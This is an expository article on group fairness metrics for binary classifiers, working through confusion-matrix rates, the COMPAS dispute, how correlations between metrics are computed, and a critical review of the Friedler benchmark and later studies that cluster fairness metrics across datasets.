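# Correlations among group fairness metrics, and what they show about the impossibility and possibility results

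## What group fairness metrics measure

A group fairness metric is a statistic that compares how a classifier treats two or more groups of people, usually divided by sex, race or age. A classifier here is any model or rule that sorts people into two classes, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will not. The metric compares some rate, such as the share of applicants the classifier approves, across the groups. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) introduced IBM's open-source toolkit of the same name (AIF360), with 71 metrics for data and models. *Fair Enough* (Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) took 26 classifier metrics from the toolkit and noted that only 13 of 60 recent papers on fairness had used more than five metrics. Using so few is a serious problem if the omitted metrics would have led to different conclusions.

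The best-known dispute over these metrics concerns COMPAS, Northpointe's software for scoring criminal defendants in the United States from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years, counting a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that 45% of the black defendants who did not reoffend had scored 5 or more, against 23% of the white defendants who did not. Northpointe replied that the score was calibrated, meaning that the same fraction of defendants with a given score reoffended in both groups (as summarised in *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026). ProPublica's own counts roughly support this, since 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white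 defendants who scored 5 or more reoffended. The two sides were comparing different measures, and no imperfect score can equalise both across the groups when they reoffend at different rates.

### Counts and rates

Most group fairness metrics start from the four counts in the confusion matrix. Among people the classifier marks positive, true positives are those whose true outcome is positive, and false positives are those whose true outcome is negative. Among people it marks negative, true negatives are those whose true outcome is negative, and false negatives are those whose true outcome is positive. The positive outcome can be good or bad. For COMPAS it is reoffending, and for a lender it is usually repaying.

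To compare groups, an analyst fills in one matrix for each. Suppose that groups A and B have 1,000 members each, that 500 people in A and 300 in B have a positive outcome, and that a classifier produces these counts:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 350 | 210 |
| False negatives | 150 | 90 |
| False positives | 100 | 140 |
| True negatives | 400 | 560 |
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.30 |
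| Selection rate | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| True positive rate | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.78 | 0.60 |

The base rate, written p, is the share of a group whose true outcome is positive. It is a property of the data, so no classifier can change it. The selection rate is the share of the group that the classifier marks positive. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of actual positives that it marks positive, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of actual negatives that it marks positive. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of those marked positive whose true outcome is positive.

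In this example the classifier makes errors at the same rates in both groups, but group B contains fewer positives and more negatives. The classifier therefore selects fewer people from B than from A (350 compared with 450), and a larger share of those it selects are false positives (140 of 350 compared with 100 of 450).

### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Many classifiers compute a score and then mark everyone above some threshold as positive. Matsui Smola and Smola define the three usual families of fairness criteria in terms of this score.

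Independence means that the score has the same distribution in both groups. For yes-or-no decisions, this becomes statistical parity, also known as demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates across groups. Analysts report departures from it either as the statistical parity difference, one group's selection rate minus the other's, or as the disparate impact ratio, one rate divided by the other. Neither measure uses the true outcome, so a perfect classifier would fail statistical parity in the example, because it would select half of A and three tenths of B. *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to Fairlearn, another open-source toolkit, shows that careless decisions can pass, using a case from the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan in which a company hires at the same rate from two groups, but carefully from one and carelessly from the other.

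Separation means that the score has the same distribution in both groups among people with the same true outcome. For decisions, this is equalized odds, which requires equal TPRs and equal FPRs. Equal opportunity requires only equal TPRs. The average odds difference is the mean of the TPR gap and the FPR gap, where a gap is the difference between the two groups' rates. These metrics treat the recorded outcome as the true outcome, but the record can be inaccurate. ProPublica, for example, used new arrests as the outcome, and Mahoney, Varshney and Hind (2020) point out in *AI Fairness* that arrest rates are higher where there are more police patrols, so arrests are a biased stand-in for crimes.

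Sufficiency means that people with the same score s have positive outcomes at the same rate in both groups. Calibration within groups is the special case in which that rate equals s, so 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 in each group have positive outcomes. The literature often uses "calibration" for both, but Northpointe's defence was strictly a claim of sufficiency, since a COMPAS score of 7 is not a probability. For yes-or-no decisions, sufficiency requires the rate of positive outcomes to be equal across groups both among people the classifier marks positive and among those it marks negative. Predictive parity requires this only among people marked positive, which means equal PPVs across groups.

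The next table applies these metrics to the example and to ProPublica's published counts. Differences are B minus A in the first column and black minus white defendants in the second. Ratios are B divided by A in the first column and black divided by white defendants in the second.

| Metric | Family | Example | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | Independence | −0.10 | 0.24 |
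| Disparate impact ratio | Independence | 0.78 | 1.69 |
| TPR gap (equal opportunity) | Separation | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| FPR gap | Separation | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Average odds difference | Separation | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| PPV gap (predictive parity) | Sufficiency | −0.18 | 0.04 |

The example satisfies equalized odds exactly but fails statistical parity and predictive parity. COMPAS comes close to satisfying predictive parity but is far from satisfying the other metrics. The groups' base rates differ in both cases, at 0.50 and 0.30 in the example and 0.51 and 0.39 for COMPAS in Broward County.

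### Choices that change the number

Correlating two metrics requires first deciding how to compute them, and toolkits differ on this more than their shared terms suggest.

Analysts must decide which outcome to call positive. ProPublica counted people who reoffended as positives, while Bellamy and colleagues, using the same data, chose "did not recidivate" as the favourable label. This choice swaps false positives and false negatives. The 0.21 gap that ProPublica reported in FPR becomes a gap in TPR with the opposite sign, and so a failure of equal opportunity. The statistical parity difference only changes sign, but the disparate impact ratio changes from 1.69 to 0.63.

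Differences and ratios agree on where perfect equality lies, at 0 for a difference and 1 for a ratio, but away from that point they can also rank classifiers in opposite orders. A classifier with selection rates of 0.10 and 0.05 for two groups has a difference of 0.05 and a ratio of 0.50. One with rates of 0.80 and 0.70 has a difference of 0.10 and a ratio of 0.88, so it is further from equality by difference but closer by ratio. A set of models whose overall selection rates vary widely will contain many such pairs. Mahoney and colleagues nevertheless advise users to pick whichever measure they find more comfortable, because the two "essentially convey the same information".

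Fairness metrics can report the gap between groups with a sign, which shows which group does better, or as an absolute value, which shows only how far apart the groups are. AIF360 subtracts the privileged group's rate from the unprivileged group's, so a negative statistical parity difference means an advantage for the privileged group. Fairlearn subtracts the lowest group rate from the highest, which extends easily to three or more groups but loses the direction. The sign matters most when a metric averages several gaps, because gaps in opposite directions cancel. If group B has a TPR 0.10 above group A's and an FPR 0.10 below it, the signed average odds difference is 0, even though equalized odds fails. Fairlearn avoids this by reporting the larger of the two absolute gaps. Majumder and colleagues sensibly list signed and absolute average odds as separate metrics, since a model can score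 perfectly on the signed version and poorly on the absolute one.

The last decision is the tolerance, the largest gap that still counts as satisfying a metric. Bellamy and colleagues found that users of AIF360's web demonstration wanted to see a coloured band of values that count as fair. Holistic AI's *Metrics*, the documentation of a similar library, gives the usual limits, which are −0.1 to 0.1 for differences and 0.8 to 1.2 for the disparate impact ratio. *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* (2022) instead uses 1.25 as the ratio's upper limit. Because 1.25 is 1 divided by 0.8, the verdict is the same whichever group's selection rate is the numerator. With a limit of 1.2, a ratio of 1.23 fails, but its inverse, 0.81, passes.

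None of these limits has a strong justification. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) treats 0.1 as a research convention with no legal force in the fields the paper covers. The 0.8 limit comes from the four-fifths rule of US federal employment law, where a ratio below 0.8 can serve as first evidence of discrimination, but a court would still look at the details of the case. Fairlearn's guide calls the rule invalid outside that setting. Studies still use these limits to decide what to report as fair. In the example above, the statistical parity difference of −0.10 is exactly on the boundary, while the disparate impact ratio of 0.78, computed from the same two selection rates, is outside its limit.

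### What a metric correlation is

A metric correlation is the correlation between two fairness metrics over a set of trained models or data splits. It is computed from a table with one row per model and one column per metric. In the made-up table below, model 3 is the classifier from the example, and all five models have the same TPR (0.70) and FPR (0.20) for group A. The rate at which they select people from group B increases from model 1 to model 5. All gaps are signed and computed as B minus A.

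| Model | TPR in B | FPR in B | Statistical parity difference | TPR gap | PPV gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | −0.265 | −0.20 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.06 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.00 | −0.18 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.22 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.10 | −0.24 |

The Pearson and Spearman correlations are two common ways to summarize the relation between two columns as one number. The Pearson correlation is the covariance of the columns divided by the product of their standard deviations. It equals 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and −1 when they lie on a falling one. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks instead of values, so it equals 1 when one metric always rises with the other and −1 when it always falls as the other rises, even if the relation is not linear. It is also less sensitive to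 a single extreme model. In this table, the Pearson correlation between the statistical parity difference and the TPR gap is 0.996, and the Spearman correlation is 1. For the statistical parity difference and the PPV gap, they are −0.99 and −1.

Two metrics can have a correlation near 1 and still classify different models as fair. Statistical parity holds in model 5, and equal opportunity in model 3. The two columns rise together, but from model 2 onwards the TPR gap stays 0.10 above the statistical parity difference. A correlation coefficient ignores constant offsets.

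Taking absolute values makes the offset affect the correlation again. The Pearson correlation between the statistical parity difference and the TPR gap then drops from 0.996 to 0.63. Among models 3, 4 and 5 alone, it goes from exactly 1 to exactly −1, because the models closer to statistical parity are further from equal opportunity. Studies of the same models can therefore report opposite results depending on whether they correlate signed or absolute gaps. Absolute gaps are more useful for choosing the fairest model by either metric, because they measure distance from zero.

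The coefficient also depends on what varies from row to row. In some studies, each row is a different random split of one dataset, and the same learning method is retrained and tested on each split. Bellamy and colleagues drew 25 such splits for every point they plotted, and the fairness metrics varied far more than accuracy did, especially on a German credit dataset of only 1,000 records. Much of that variation is sampling noise. The online textbook chapter *Group Fairness Metrics* gives an example from synthetic hiring data where one subgroup has 22 members and a selection rate of 0.23. The standard error of that rate is about 0.09, nearly as large as the usual tolerance. Because the same few people count toward both the selection rate and the TPR, a random split can shift both at once, and the resulting correlation reflects who happened to be in the test set.

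In other studies the rows are different models on the same data. The models may differ in their learning method, their threshold, or whether they use mitigation, which means changing a model's data, training or outputs to reduce a fairness gap. The base rates stay the same, and the correlation describes how modelling decisions change the metrics. Bellamy and colleagues compared nine mitigation methods this way and remarked that their four metrics (statistical parity difference, disparate impact ratio, average odds difference and TPR gap) "seem to be correlated", an impression they drew from a chart of results on census income data.

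When the rows come from several datasets, the base rates also vary, and pooling can mislead. Fairlearn's guide recounts the standard example, graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. Men were more likely than women to be admitted overall, but of 85 departments, only four showed a bias against women and six showed a bias against men. Correlations between metrics can reverse in the same way. If one dataset has large gaps on every metric and another has small gaps on every metric, the pooled correlation between two metrics will be strongly positive even if, among the models trained on each dataset, one gap grows as the other shrinks.

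## The Friedler benchmark and its two groups of measures

*A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018) provided the best-known early evidence that fairness metrics correlate, although its aim was to compare algorithms designed to make classifiers fairer. Researchers had often tested such algorithms with their own data preparation and on only one or two measures, which made published results hard to compare. The paper introduced an open benchmark that runs every algorithm on the same prepared data and the same training and test splits, and computes the same measures for each run. This makes it possible to correlate the measures across runs.

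### Datasets, algorithms and splits

The benchmark uses five datasets that were already common in fairness research. The last column of the table gives the approximate size of a test set containing a third of the records.

| Dataset | People | Outcome to predict | Sensitive attributes | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ricci | 118 | Promotion of a firefighter | Race | 39 |
| Adult Income | 30,162 | Income above $50,000 a year | Race, sex | 10,054 |
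| German Credit | 1,000 | Good or bad credit risk | Sex, age | 333 |
| ProPublica recidivism | 6,167 | Rearrest within two years | Race, sex | 2,056 |
| ProPublica violent recidivism | 4,010 | Rearrest for a violent crime within two years | Race, sex | 1,337 |

The Ricci data come from a US Supreme Court case, *Ricci v. DeStefano*, about a promotion exam in which candidates needed a combined score of at least 70. Adult Income is an extract from the 1994 US census. Its training portion has 32,561 records, of which the benchmark drops 2,399 because they have missing values. In German Credit, the benchmark divides people by age at 25, a cut-off an earlier paper chose because it showed the most discrimination.

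Friedler and colleagues compared four fairness-aware algorithms with four ordinary ones: support vector machines (SVMs), decision trees, Gaussian naive Bayes and logistic regression. The fairness-aware algorithms work in different ways:

- Calders and Verwer (2010) train a separate naive Bayes model for each group, then repeatedly adjust the probabilities and retrain to bring the groups' selection rates closer together.
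- Feldman and colleagues (2015) change the training data so that each attribute has the same distribution in every group. They leave the labels alone and pass the result to an ordinary classifier.
- Kamishima and colleagues (2012) add a penalty to logistic regression that grows with the dependence between the predictions and the sensitive attribute.
- Zafar and colleagues (2017) train a classifier under a limit on the covariance between its output and the sensitive attribute.

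Each method has a tuning parameter, which in most cases controls the tradeoff between accuracy and fairness, and the benchmark tests a range of values for it. For Feldman and colleagues' method, it tests 21 values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05.

All four methods are designed to equalize selection rates, a criterion called independence. None is designed to equalize error rates, and none is a post-processing method, which adjusts the outputs of a finished model. Changing the tuning parameter therefore affects selection rates first, and any change in error rates is a side effect. The benchmark has no direct evidence of how the measures would relate under a method that targets error rates.

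For each algorithm and dataset, Friedler and colleagues drew ten random splits, with two thirds of the records for training and one third for testing. The fairness measures varied considerably between splits, which they believed nobody had reported before. *Stable and Fair Classification* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2019) quotes two of the benchmark's standard deviations for a selection-rate measure on the Adult dataset, 2.4% for Kamishima and colleagues' method with respect to race and 4.1% for Zafar and colleagues' method with respect to sex. When Huang and Vishnoi added a term to the training objective that penalises complex models, the 4.1% fell to about 1%, and accuracy fell by at most 1.5%. Much of the original variation must therefore have come from the training method's sensitivity to its data, and not only from which records were in the test set.

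### The measures

The benchmark records each run's overall accuracy, TPR, true negative rate (TNR, which is 1 minus the FPR) and balanced classification rate (BCR, the mean of the TPR and TNR). The next table lists the benchmark's fairness measures and their values for the example of groups A and B, with A as the privileged group. The prefix "s-" marks a measure computed within one group, s.

| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
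|---|---|---|
| DI | Unprivileged group's selection rate divided by the privileged group's | 0.78 |
| CV | 1 minus the privileged group's lead in selection rate | 0.90 |
| s-Accuracy | Share of the group classified correctly | 0.75 in A, 0.77 in B |
| s-TPR | TPR in the group | 0.70 in both |
| s-TNR | TNR in the group | 0.80 in both |
| s-BCR | Mean of the group's TPR and TNR | 0.75 in both |
| s-Calibration+ | PPV in the group | 0.78 in A, 0.60 in B |
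| s-Calibration− | Share of actual positives among those marked negative | 0.27 in A, 0.14 in B |

DI is the disparate impact ratio, and CV, named after Calders and Verwer, is 1 plus the statistical parity difference. The preprint misleadingly describes DI and CV as measures based on "base rates", but they use selection rates. It also misleadingly gives PPV as another name for TPR, although in group A of the example the PPV is 0.78 and the TPR is 0.70.

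DI and CV each give one number for a pair of groups. The other measures give one number per group, so an analyst has to combine the groups' values before computing correlations. The preprint allows three ways of doing this: taking the mean over the groups, dividing each group's value by the privileged group's, or subtracting each group's shortfall from 1. Only the last two compare the groups.

### The reported correlations

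Friedler and colleagues found two main groups of measures. DI and CV correlate closely with each other, as expected, because they are a ratio and a difference of the same two rates. The measures conditioned on group, such as s-TPR and s-TNR, also correlate closely with one another, which surprised the team. The exception is s-Calibration−, which correlates much more closely with DI and CV than with the other group-conditioned measures. Overall accuracy correlates with the group-conditioned measures.

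They concluded that it matters little which group-conditioned measure a researcher uses, and that the much-discussed trade-off between fairness and accuracy applies mainly to selection-rate measures. In their introduction they go further, stating that techniques that optimise one measure often do well on another. The text gives no coefficients, so readers must judge the strength of the correlations from a chart.

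The team computed the correlations with the Stahel-Donoho estimator, which limits the influence of unusual runs. For two measures, each run is a point in the plane. The estimator projects all the points onto a line and finds each point's distance from the median, in units of the median absolute deviation. It repeats this for lines in many directions and keeps each point's largest distance. It then gives points with large distances small weights and computes the correlation from the weighted variances and covariance.

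For example, suppose that in nine runs one measure rises from 0.01 to 0.09 in equal steps while the other falls from 0.09 to 0.01, and that a tenth run scores 0.50 on both. The Pearson correlation is −1 for the first nine runs but 0.94 for all ten. The Stahel-Donoho estimator gives the tenth run almost no weight and returns a value close to −1. This is useful when the outlying run is a failure, such as a model that marks nearly everyone positive. But the estimator also gives little weight to a run in which two measures that usually agree diverge, and that run matters most to someone who wants to use one measure in place of the other.

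The measures also show which group has the advantage. Friedler and colleagues deliberately did not take the absolute value in CV for this reason. Direction affects the correlations here, as it did for gaps. In the five made-up models used earlier, the ratio of B's TPR to A's has a Pearson correlation of −0.99 with the ratio of B's TNR to A's, because selecting more people from B raises the first and lowers the second. Replacing each ratio with its distance from 1 changes the correlation to 0.98. Both ratios equal 1 in model 3, so they agree on which model is fairest despite their strong negative correlation.

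### Disparity or performance

The preprint does not state which way of combining the groups its correlation chart uses, and the meaning of the second group of measures depends on it. Consider four runs of an algorithm on data in which group A has 500 actual positives and group B has 300:

| Run | TPR in A | TPR in B | Overall TPR | Mean of the two TPRs | B's TPR divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
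| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

From run 1 to run 4, the classifier gets better at finding positives in both groups, but it improves more in group A. The mean TPR and the disparity between the groups both increase. A researcher who treated the mean as a fairness measure and correlated it with other measures would be studying performance.

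If the chart uses means, the finding about accuracy follows almost entirely from arithmetic. Overall TPR is a mean of the group TPRs, weighted by each group's share of the actual positives, so it would almost certainly correlate with their simple mean. The same holds for TNR and for accuracy. The finding would then not show whether accurate classifiers treat groups more equally, and it could not support the conclusion that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy mainly concerns selection rates. If the chart uses ratios or differences, both findings are about disparity, and the one about accuracy is interesting because runs with higher accuracy also had systematically different gaps between the groups.

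The text gives some support to each reading. Friedler and colleagues write that they normalised all the fairness measures so that 1 means perfect fairness. This is true of the ratios and differences, but a mean TPR of 1 means that the classifier finds every positive. They also call the link with accuracy surprising, which would be odd if they had correlated accuracy with averages of itself. But they discuss s-TPR and s-Calibration− in the results without mentioning any comparison with the privileged group, and they define the two calibration measures only after giving the rules for combining groups.

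The code is public. According to PyPI's *Fairness-aware machine learning* page, one script writes the metrics for each dataset to a results directory and another generates the graphs, so a rerun could settle the question. Without that check, the correlation between DI and CV is the only one in the chart that certainly concerns disparity. It is also the least informative, because both measures are calculated from the same two selection rates.

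### The trade-off on Adult

Friedler and colleagues thought that the metrics still conflicted despite the correlations. They cite the impossibility results of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg and colleagues, which show that calibration and equal error rates conflict when base rates differ, and looked for this conflict in their own runs. For the Adult dataset, they plotted s-Calibration− against TPR for all the algorithms, with one dot per split. They report a clear trade-off for each algorithm, with different algorithms at different places along the line.

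Groups A and B show how such a trade-off arises between two measures of disparity. Both groups have a TPR of 0.70, but among people the classifier marks negative, 27% in A and 14% in B are actual positives. To raise B's figure to 27% while keeping its FPR at 0.20, the classifier would have to miss more of B's positives, lowering B's TPR from 0.70 to 0.30. Because B has a lower base rate, equalising one measure makes the other unequal.

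But the plot is evidence of this conflict only if its axes compare the groups. Within a single group, s-Calibration− equals p(1 − TPR) divided by 1 minus the selection rate. If B's TPR rises from 0.70 to 0.80 while its FPR stays the same, s-Calibration− falls from 0.14 to 0.10. Plotting many such runs would give a falling line even if the data contained only one group. This is not a trade-off in the ordinary sense, because the classifier finds more of the positives and leaves fewer among the people it rejects. The preprint's caption makes it harder to rule out that the axes show values within a single group, because it labels one of the two quantities TPR, without the prefix for groups.

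On either reading, the plot shows how the word "correlated" can mislead, since a clear trade-off across runs is a strong negative correlation.

### Two pairings of dataset and algorithm

The benchmark has eight algorithms and five datasets, which makes at least 40 pairings, and the correlation chart covers two of them. Friedler and colleagues introduce the chart by referring to results "across many algorithms", but within each half the algorithm is fixed, and the rows differ only in the split and the tuning parameter. The chart can therefore show that changing the parameter or split tends to shift several measures at once, but not that an algorithm that does well on one measure does well on another, which would require rows from different algorithms. The introduction's claim about techniques that optimise one measure goes beyond what the chart can support, though it may still be true. Another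 result from the benchmark gives some reason to doubt it, since no algorithm was best on all datasets and the algorithms' predictions differed considerably.

The number of rows also overstates the amount of evidence. Ten splits and 21 parameter values would give 210 runs of Feldman and colleagues' method on only ten test sets, and any two of those test sets share about a third of their members on average. Sampling noise can also add to the correlations on the smaller datasets. A Ricci test set has about 39 people, and in a group of 20, changing one decision moves the selection rate by 0.05.

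The two groups of measures may reflect more than chance, since some of the relations follow from the definitions. A later study, *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), tested 56 combinations of task and model and found that some pairs of metrics correlate in nearly all of them, while the correlations between other pairs vary. But two pairings are too few to show which of the benchmark's correlations are stable.

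### The recommended minimal set

The preprint ends by advising researchers to introduce a new fairness measure only if it behaves fundamentally differently from existing ones. It recommends "class-sensitive error rates" together with either DI or CV as a good minimal set. "Class-sensitive" is ambiguous because the preprint uses "class" for both outcomes and protected groups, but the advice makes most sense if it means error rates computed separately for each group. Reporting these rates side by side would also avoid the problem of averages.

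*A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* kept its main correlation result when it moved from preprint to the proceedings of the 2019 Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. The published abstract repeats the preprint's sentence about strongly correlated measures word for word. It adds that fairness-preserving algorithms are sensitive to "different forms of preprocessing" as well as to the choice of split, which the preprint had already reported in its body. For example, Feldman and colleagues' method with an SVM was consistently more accurate when race was coded as white or non-white than when the separate categories were kept. DI depended less on the coding, although it still varied somewhat for the SVM versions.

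The minimal set is a reasonable way to avoid reporting ten nearly identical numbers. It keeps one measure from each of the two groups, so nobody has to infer error rates from selection rates. However, it includes no measure of calibration. That would be harmless if PPV gaps always followed error-rate gaps, but they don't in the COMPAS data, which the benchmark itself uses. An auditor who computed only the recommended measures for COMPAS would find a large disparity on each and miss the small PPV gap that supports Northpointe's defence.

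## Later studies that cluster metrics across datasets

The correlation chart by Friedler and colleagues covered two pairings of dataset and algorithm, too few to show whether the same metrics correlate elsewhere. Later studies trained more kinds of model on more datasets, and some used clustering algorithms to group the metrics. These studies confirm that many metrics overlap, but the groups change between datasets, and some of the overlap occurs only because the same quantity appears twice in a study's list of metrics.

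### Thirteen rates in two clusters

In *Addressing multiple metrics of group fairness in data-driven decision making*, Miron, Tolan and colleagues (2020) trained seven kinds of model, including logistic regression, random forests and a neural network, on two datasets about reoffending and two about lending. The reoffending datasets were COMPAS and YouthCAT, which covers 4,753 young offenders in Catalonia. The lending datasets were German Credit and a dataset of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. None of the models used bias mitigation.

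For each model, the team computed 13 rates within each group. Eight of them form four pairs of complements, which always add up to 1:

| Rate | Complement |
|---|---|
| TPR | False negative rate (FNR): share of actual positives marked negative |
| True negative rate (TNR) | FPR |
| PPV | False discovery rate (FDR): share of those marked positive whose true outcome is negative |
| Negative predictive value (NPV): share of those marked negative whose true outcome is negative | False omission rate (FOR): share of those marked negative whose true outcome is positive |

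The other five are accuracy, balanced accuracy (the mean of TPR and TNR), AUC (how well the score separates positives from negatives across all thresholds), the selection rate, and the number of people selected from the group divided by the size of the whole dataset. Because it divides by the whole dataset, this last metric tends to be high for a large group regardless of how the classifier treats that group.

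The team built a table of results with one row for each combination of group and model and one column for each rate, then correlated the columns. Each entry is a single group's rate, such as a TPR of 0.70, so the correlations do not directly show whether models with a large TPR gap between groups also have a large PPV gap.

Miron and colleagues then clustered the metrics hierarchically, starting with each metric in its own cluster and repeatedly merging the two clusters whose members had the highest average correlation. For COMPAS defendants grouped by race, this produced two main clusters. One contains accuracy, balanced accuracy, AUC, TPR, TNR, PPV and NPV. The other contains FNR, FPR, FDR, FOR and the two selection rates. Miron and colleagues consider this consistent with Friedler and colleagues' findings.

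Part of this result follows from the choice of metrics. If a group's TPR rises from 0.60 to 0.70, its FNR falls from 0.40 to 0.30, so complements like these always have a correlation of −1. Because the method uses signed correlations, it treats complements as far apart as two metrics can be. If a list contained only pairs of complements, the method would end with two clusters whatever the data, each containing one member of every pair. This is because a cluster never has a positive average correlation with the cluster of its own complements. Given any other cluster, it has an average correlation of at least zero with either that cluster or that cluster's complements, so the method merges it with one of those first.

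Removing FNR, FPR, FDR and FOR leaves a cluster of seven measures of correctness and a cluster of two selection rates. This resembles the split between selection-rate measures and the rest in the Friedler benchmark, but the clusters are loose. Miron and colleagues note that TPR and the selection rate do not cluster closely with other metrics. Both of the models they plotted had a higher TPR and a lower TNR for African-American defendants, although TPR and TNR are in the same cluster.

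The team also ran a principal component analysis, which replaces the 13 columns with weighted sums of them, ordered by how much of the variance each captures. On average, the first component explained 69% of the variance and the second 26%, for a total of 95%. These figures also depend on the choice of metrics. The complements add no information and balanced accuracy is the mean of two other columns, so at most eight of the 13 columns are linearly independent. Including both a rate and its complement also doubles that rate's weight. In the COMPAS example, TPR and FNR have the largest variances and together contribute 40% of the total. Unless the team rescaled the columns first, which the paper does not report, the components mainly describe the rates that vary most. Since each component mixes many metrics, the 95% figure does not show that an auditor could report only two metrics.

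### Agreement across datasets

Miron and colleagues also tested whether the metrics relate to each other in the same way across datasets, which Friedler and colleagues had not done. They used eight combinations of dataset and protected attribute, such as COMPAS by race and YouthCAT by sex. For each combination, they listed the correlations between all pairs of the 13 metrics, then correlated the lists with each other. A value of 1 would mean that the metrics have the same pattern of correlations for both combinations.

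The results range from 0.07 to 0.91, and half of the 28 comparisons are below 0.35. This agreement is low, especially since the complements correlate at −1 in every list, which tends to make the lists look more alike.

The highest value, 0.91, is for COMPAS and YouthCAT when both are grouped by sex. The value for COMPAS grouped by sex and COMPAS grouped by race is only 0.30, although the people and the kinds of model are the same. Correlations measured for one protected attribute may therefore not hold for another, even within one dataset.

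The paper attributes the low values for German Credit to its labels, because a positive outcome is good for the person in that dataset and bad in the other three. This can't be the main explanation, because the Taiwanese data agree less with the two reoffending datasets (0.21 to 0.34) than German Credit grouped by personal status does (0.40 to 0.54), even though a positive outcome is also bad in the Taiwanese data.

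Miron and colleagues describe the clusters as similar across datasets in their results section, but conclude that the clusters "do not generalize over the analyzed datasets", and the numbers support this conclusion.

### Twenty-six metrics in seven clusters

Majumder and colleagues clustered the 26 classifier metrics they took from AIF360. They used seven datasets, ranging from records of 297 heart patients to census records of 48,842 people. The three training methods were ordinary logistic regression, reweighing (which weights training examples by their group and outcome), and the Meta Fair Classifier (which adds a fairness penalty during training). The preprint used 25 runs for each dataset, and the 2023 journal version used 100.

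They computed Spearman correlations and defined the distance between two metrics as 1 minus the absolute value of their correlation. Complements therefore have a distance of 0 and fall into the same cluster, which avoids the forced split in the work of Miron and colleagues. Both versions found the same seven clusters. The table lists the metrics in each cluster and the journal version's verdicts on COMPAS. These verdicts use the usual limits for ratios and differences, and also apply the 0.1 limit to every other metric.

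| Metrics in the cluster | Verdict on COMPAS | Datasets where members disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps and ratios in TPR, FPR, FNR and selection rate, and signed average odds difference (8 metrics) | Unfair | Adult, German, Student |
| FOR gap and ratio, error rate gap and ratio | Fair | Student, Titanic |
| FDR gap and ratio | Fair | Student |
| Absolute average odds difference, differential fairness bias amplification | Unfair | None |
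| Generalized entropy index, Theil index, coefficient of variation | Unfair | Adult, Health, Bank, Student |
| Between-group versions of those three indices (6 metrics) | Fair | Titanic |
| Overall selection rate | Unfair | (single metric) |

The largest cluster contains statistical parity and the separation metrics. Predictive parity is in a different cluster, because an FDR gap is a PPV gap with the opposite sign. This split matches the one between ProPublica's and Northpointe's measures of COMPAS.

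How similar the metrics in a cluster are depends on where the analyst stops merging clusters. A dendrogram is a tree diagram that shows the distance at which each merge happened, and cutting it at a given height keeps only the merges below that height. Majumder and colleagues cut theirs at 0.57. If the distance between two clusters is the average distance between their members, this cut allows merges at a mean absolute correlation as low as about 0.43.

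They chose 0.57 because any cut between 0.49 and 0.64 gives the same clusters. Every merge inside a cluster therefore happened at a distance of 0.49 or less, which means a mean absolute correlation of at least 0.51, while the average between any two separate clusters is at most 0.36. With a Spearman correlation of 0.51, the ranking of models by one metric explains about a quarter of the variance in their ranking by the other. Many pairs in a cluster will be much more strongly correlated than that, but membership alone doesn't guarantee it.

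These estimates hold only if the clustering uses average distances. The preprint clearly describes that method. The journal version names Ward's method, which merges the pair of clusters that least increases the variance within clusters, but then describes averaging. Both versions give the same cut and stable range, so the method probably did not change.

Majumder and colleagues pooled all seven datasets into one correlation matrix and did not publish a matrix for each, so readers cannot test whether the clusters are stable across datasets. Pooling may also have strengthened the correlations, since most of the gap metrics are, for example, within their limits on the Student data and outside them on the Titanic data.

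Mitigation can break the correlation between signed and absolute average odds. In the preprint, the ordinary logistic regression on COMPAS has a median signed value of −0.252 and a median absolute value of 0.252, so the two metrics differ only in sign. After reweighing on the heart data, the medians are −0.060 and 0.106. Once the gaps are small, some runs favour one group on TPR and the other on FPR, and these gaps offset each other in the signed average. The two metrics diverge most among the models closest to being fair, which are the ones an auditor would most want to rank.

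### Conflicting verdicts

A simple way to see disagreement between metrics is to count how many of them call a dataset unfair. In the preprint, the share of the 26 metrics ranges from 23% for Student to 77% for Titanic. The corrected range in the journal version's table is 27% to 73%, although the text still lists the old figures:

| Dataset | All 26 metrics | 16 that compare groups' rates or outcomes |
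|---|---|---|
| Adult | 58% | 75% |
| COMPAS | 54% | 63% |
| German | 50% | 56% |
| Health | 65% | 88% |
| Bank | 50% | 63% |
| Student | 27% | 25% |
| Titanic | 73% | 88% |

The middle column depends partly on which metrics AIF360 includes. Six of the 26 are between-group indices whose values are so small that they almost always pass. The overall selection rate always fails because the paper sets its ideal value at 0, so a classifier would have to reject almost everyone to pass. The last column leaves out these seven metrics and the three individual fairness indices, which measure inequality across the whole population. The remaining 16 still give conflicting results on every dataset.

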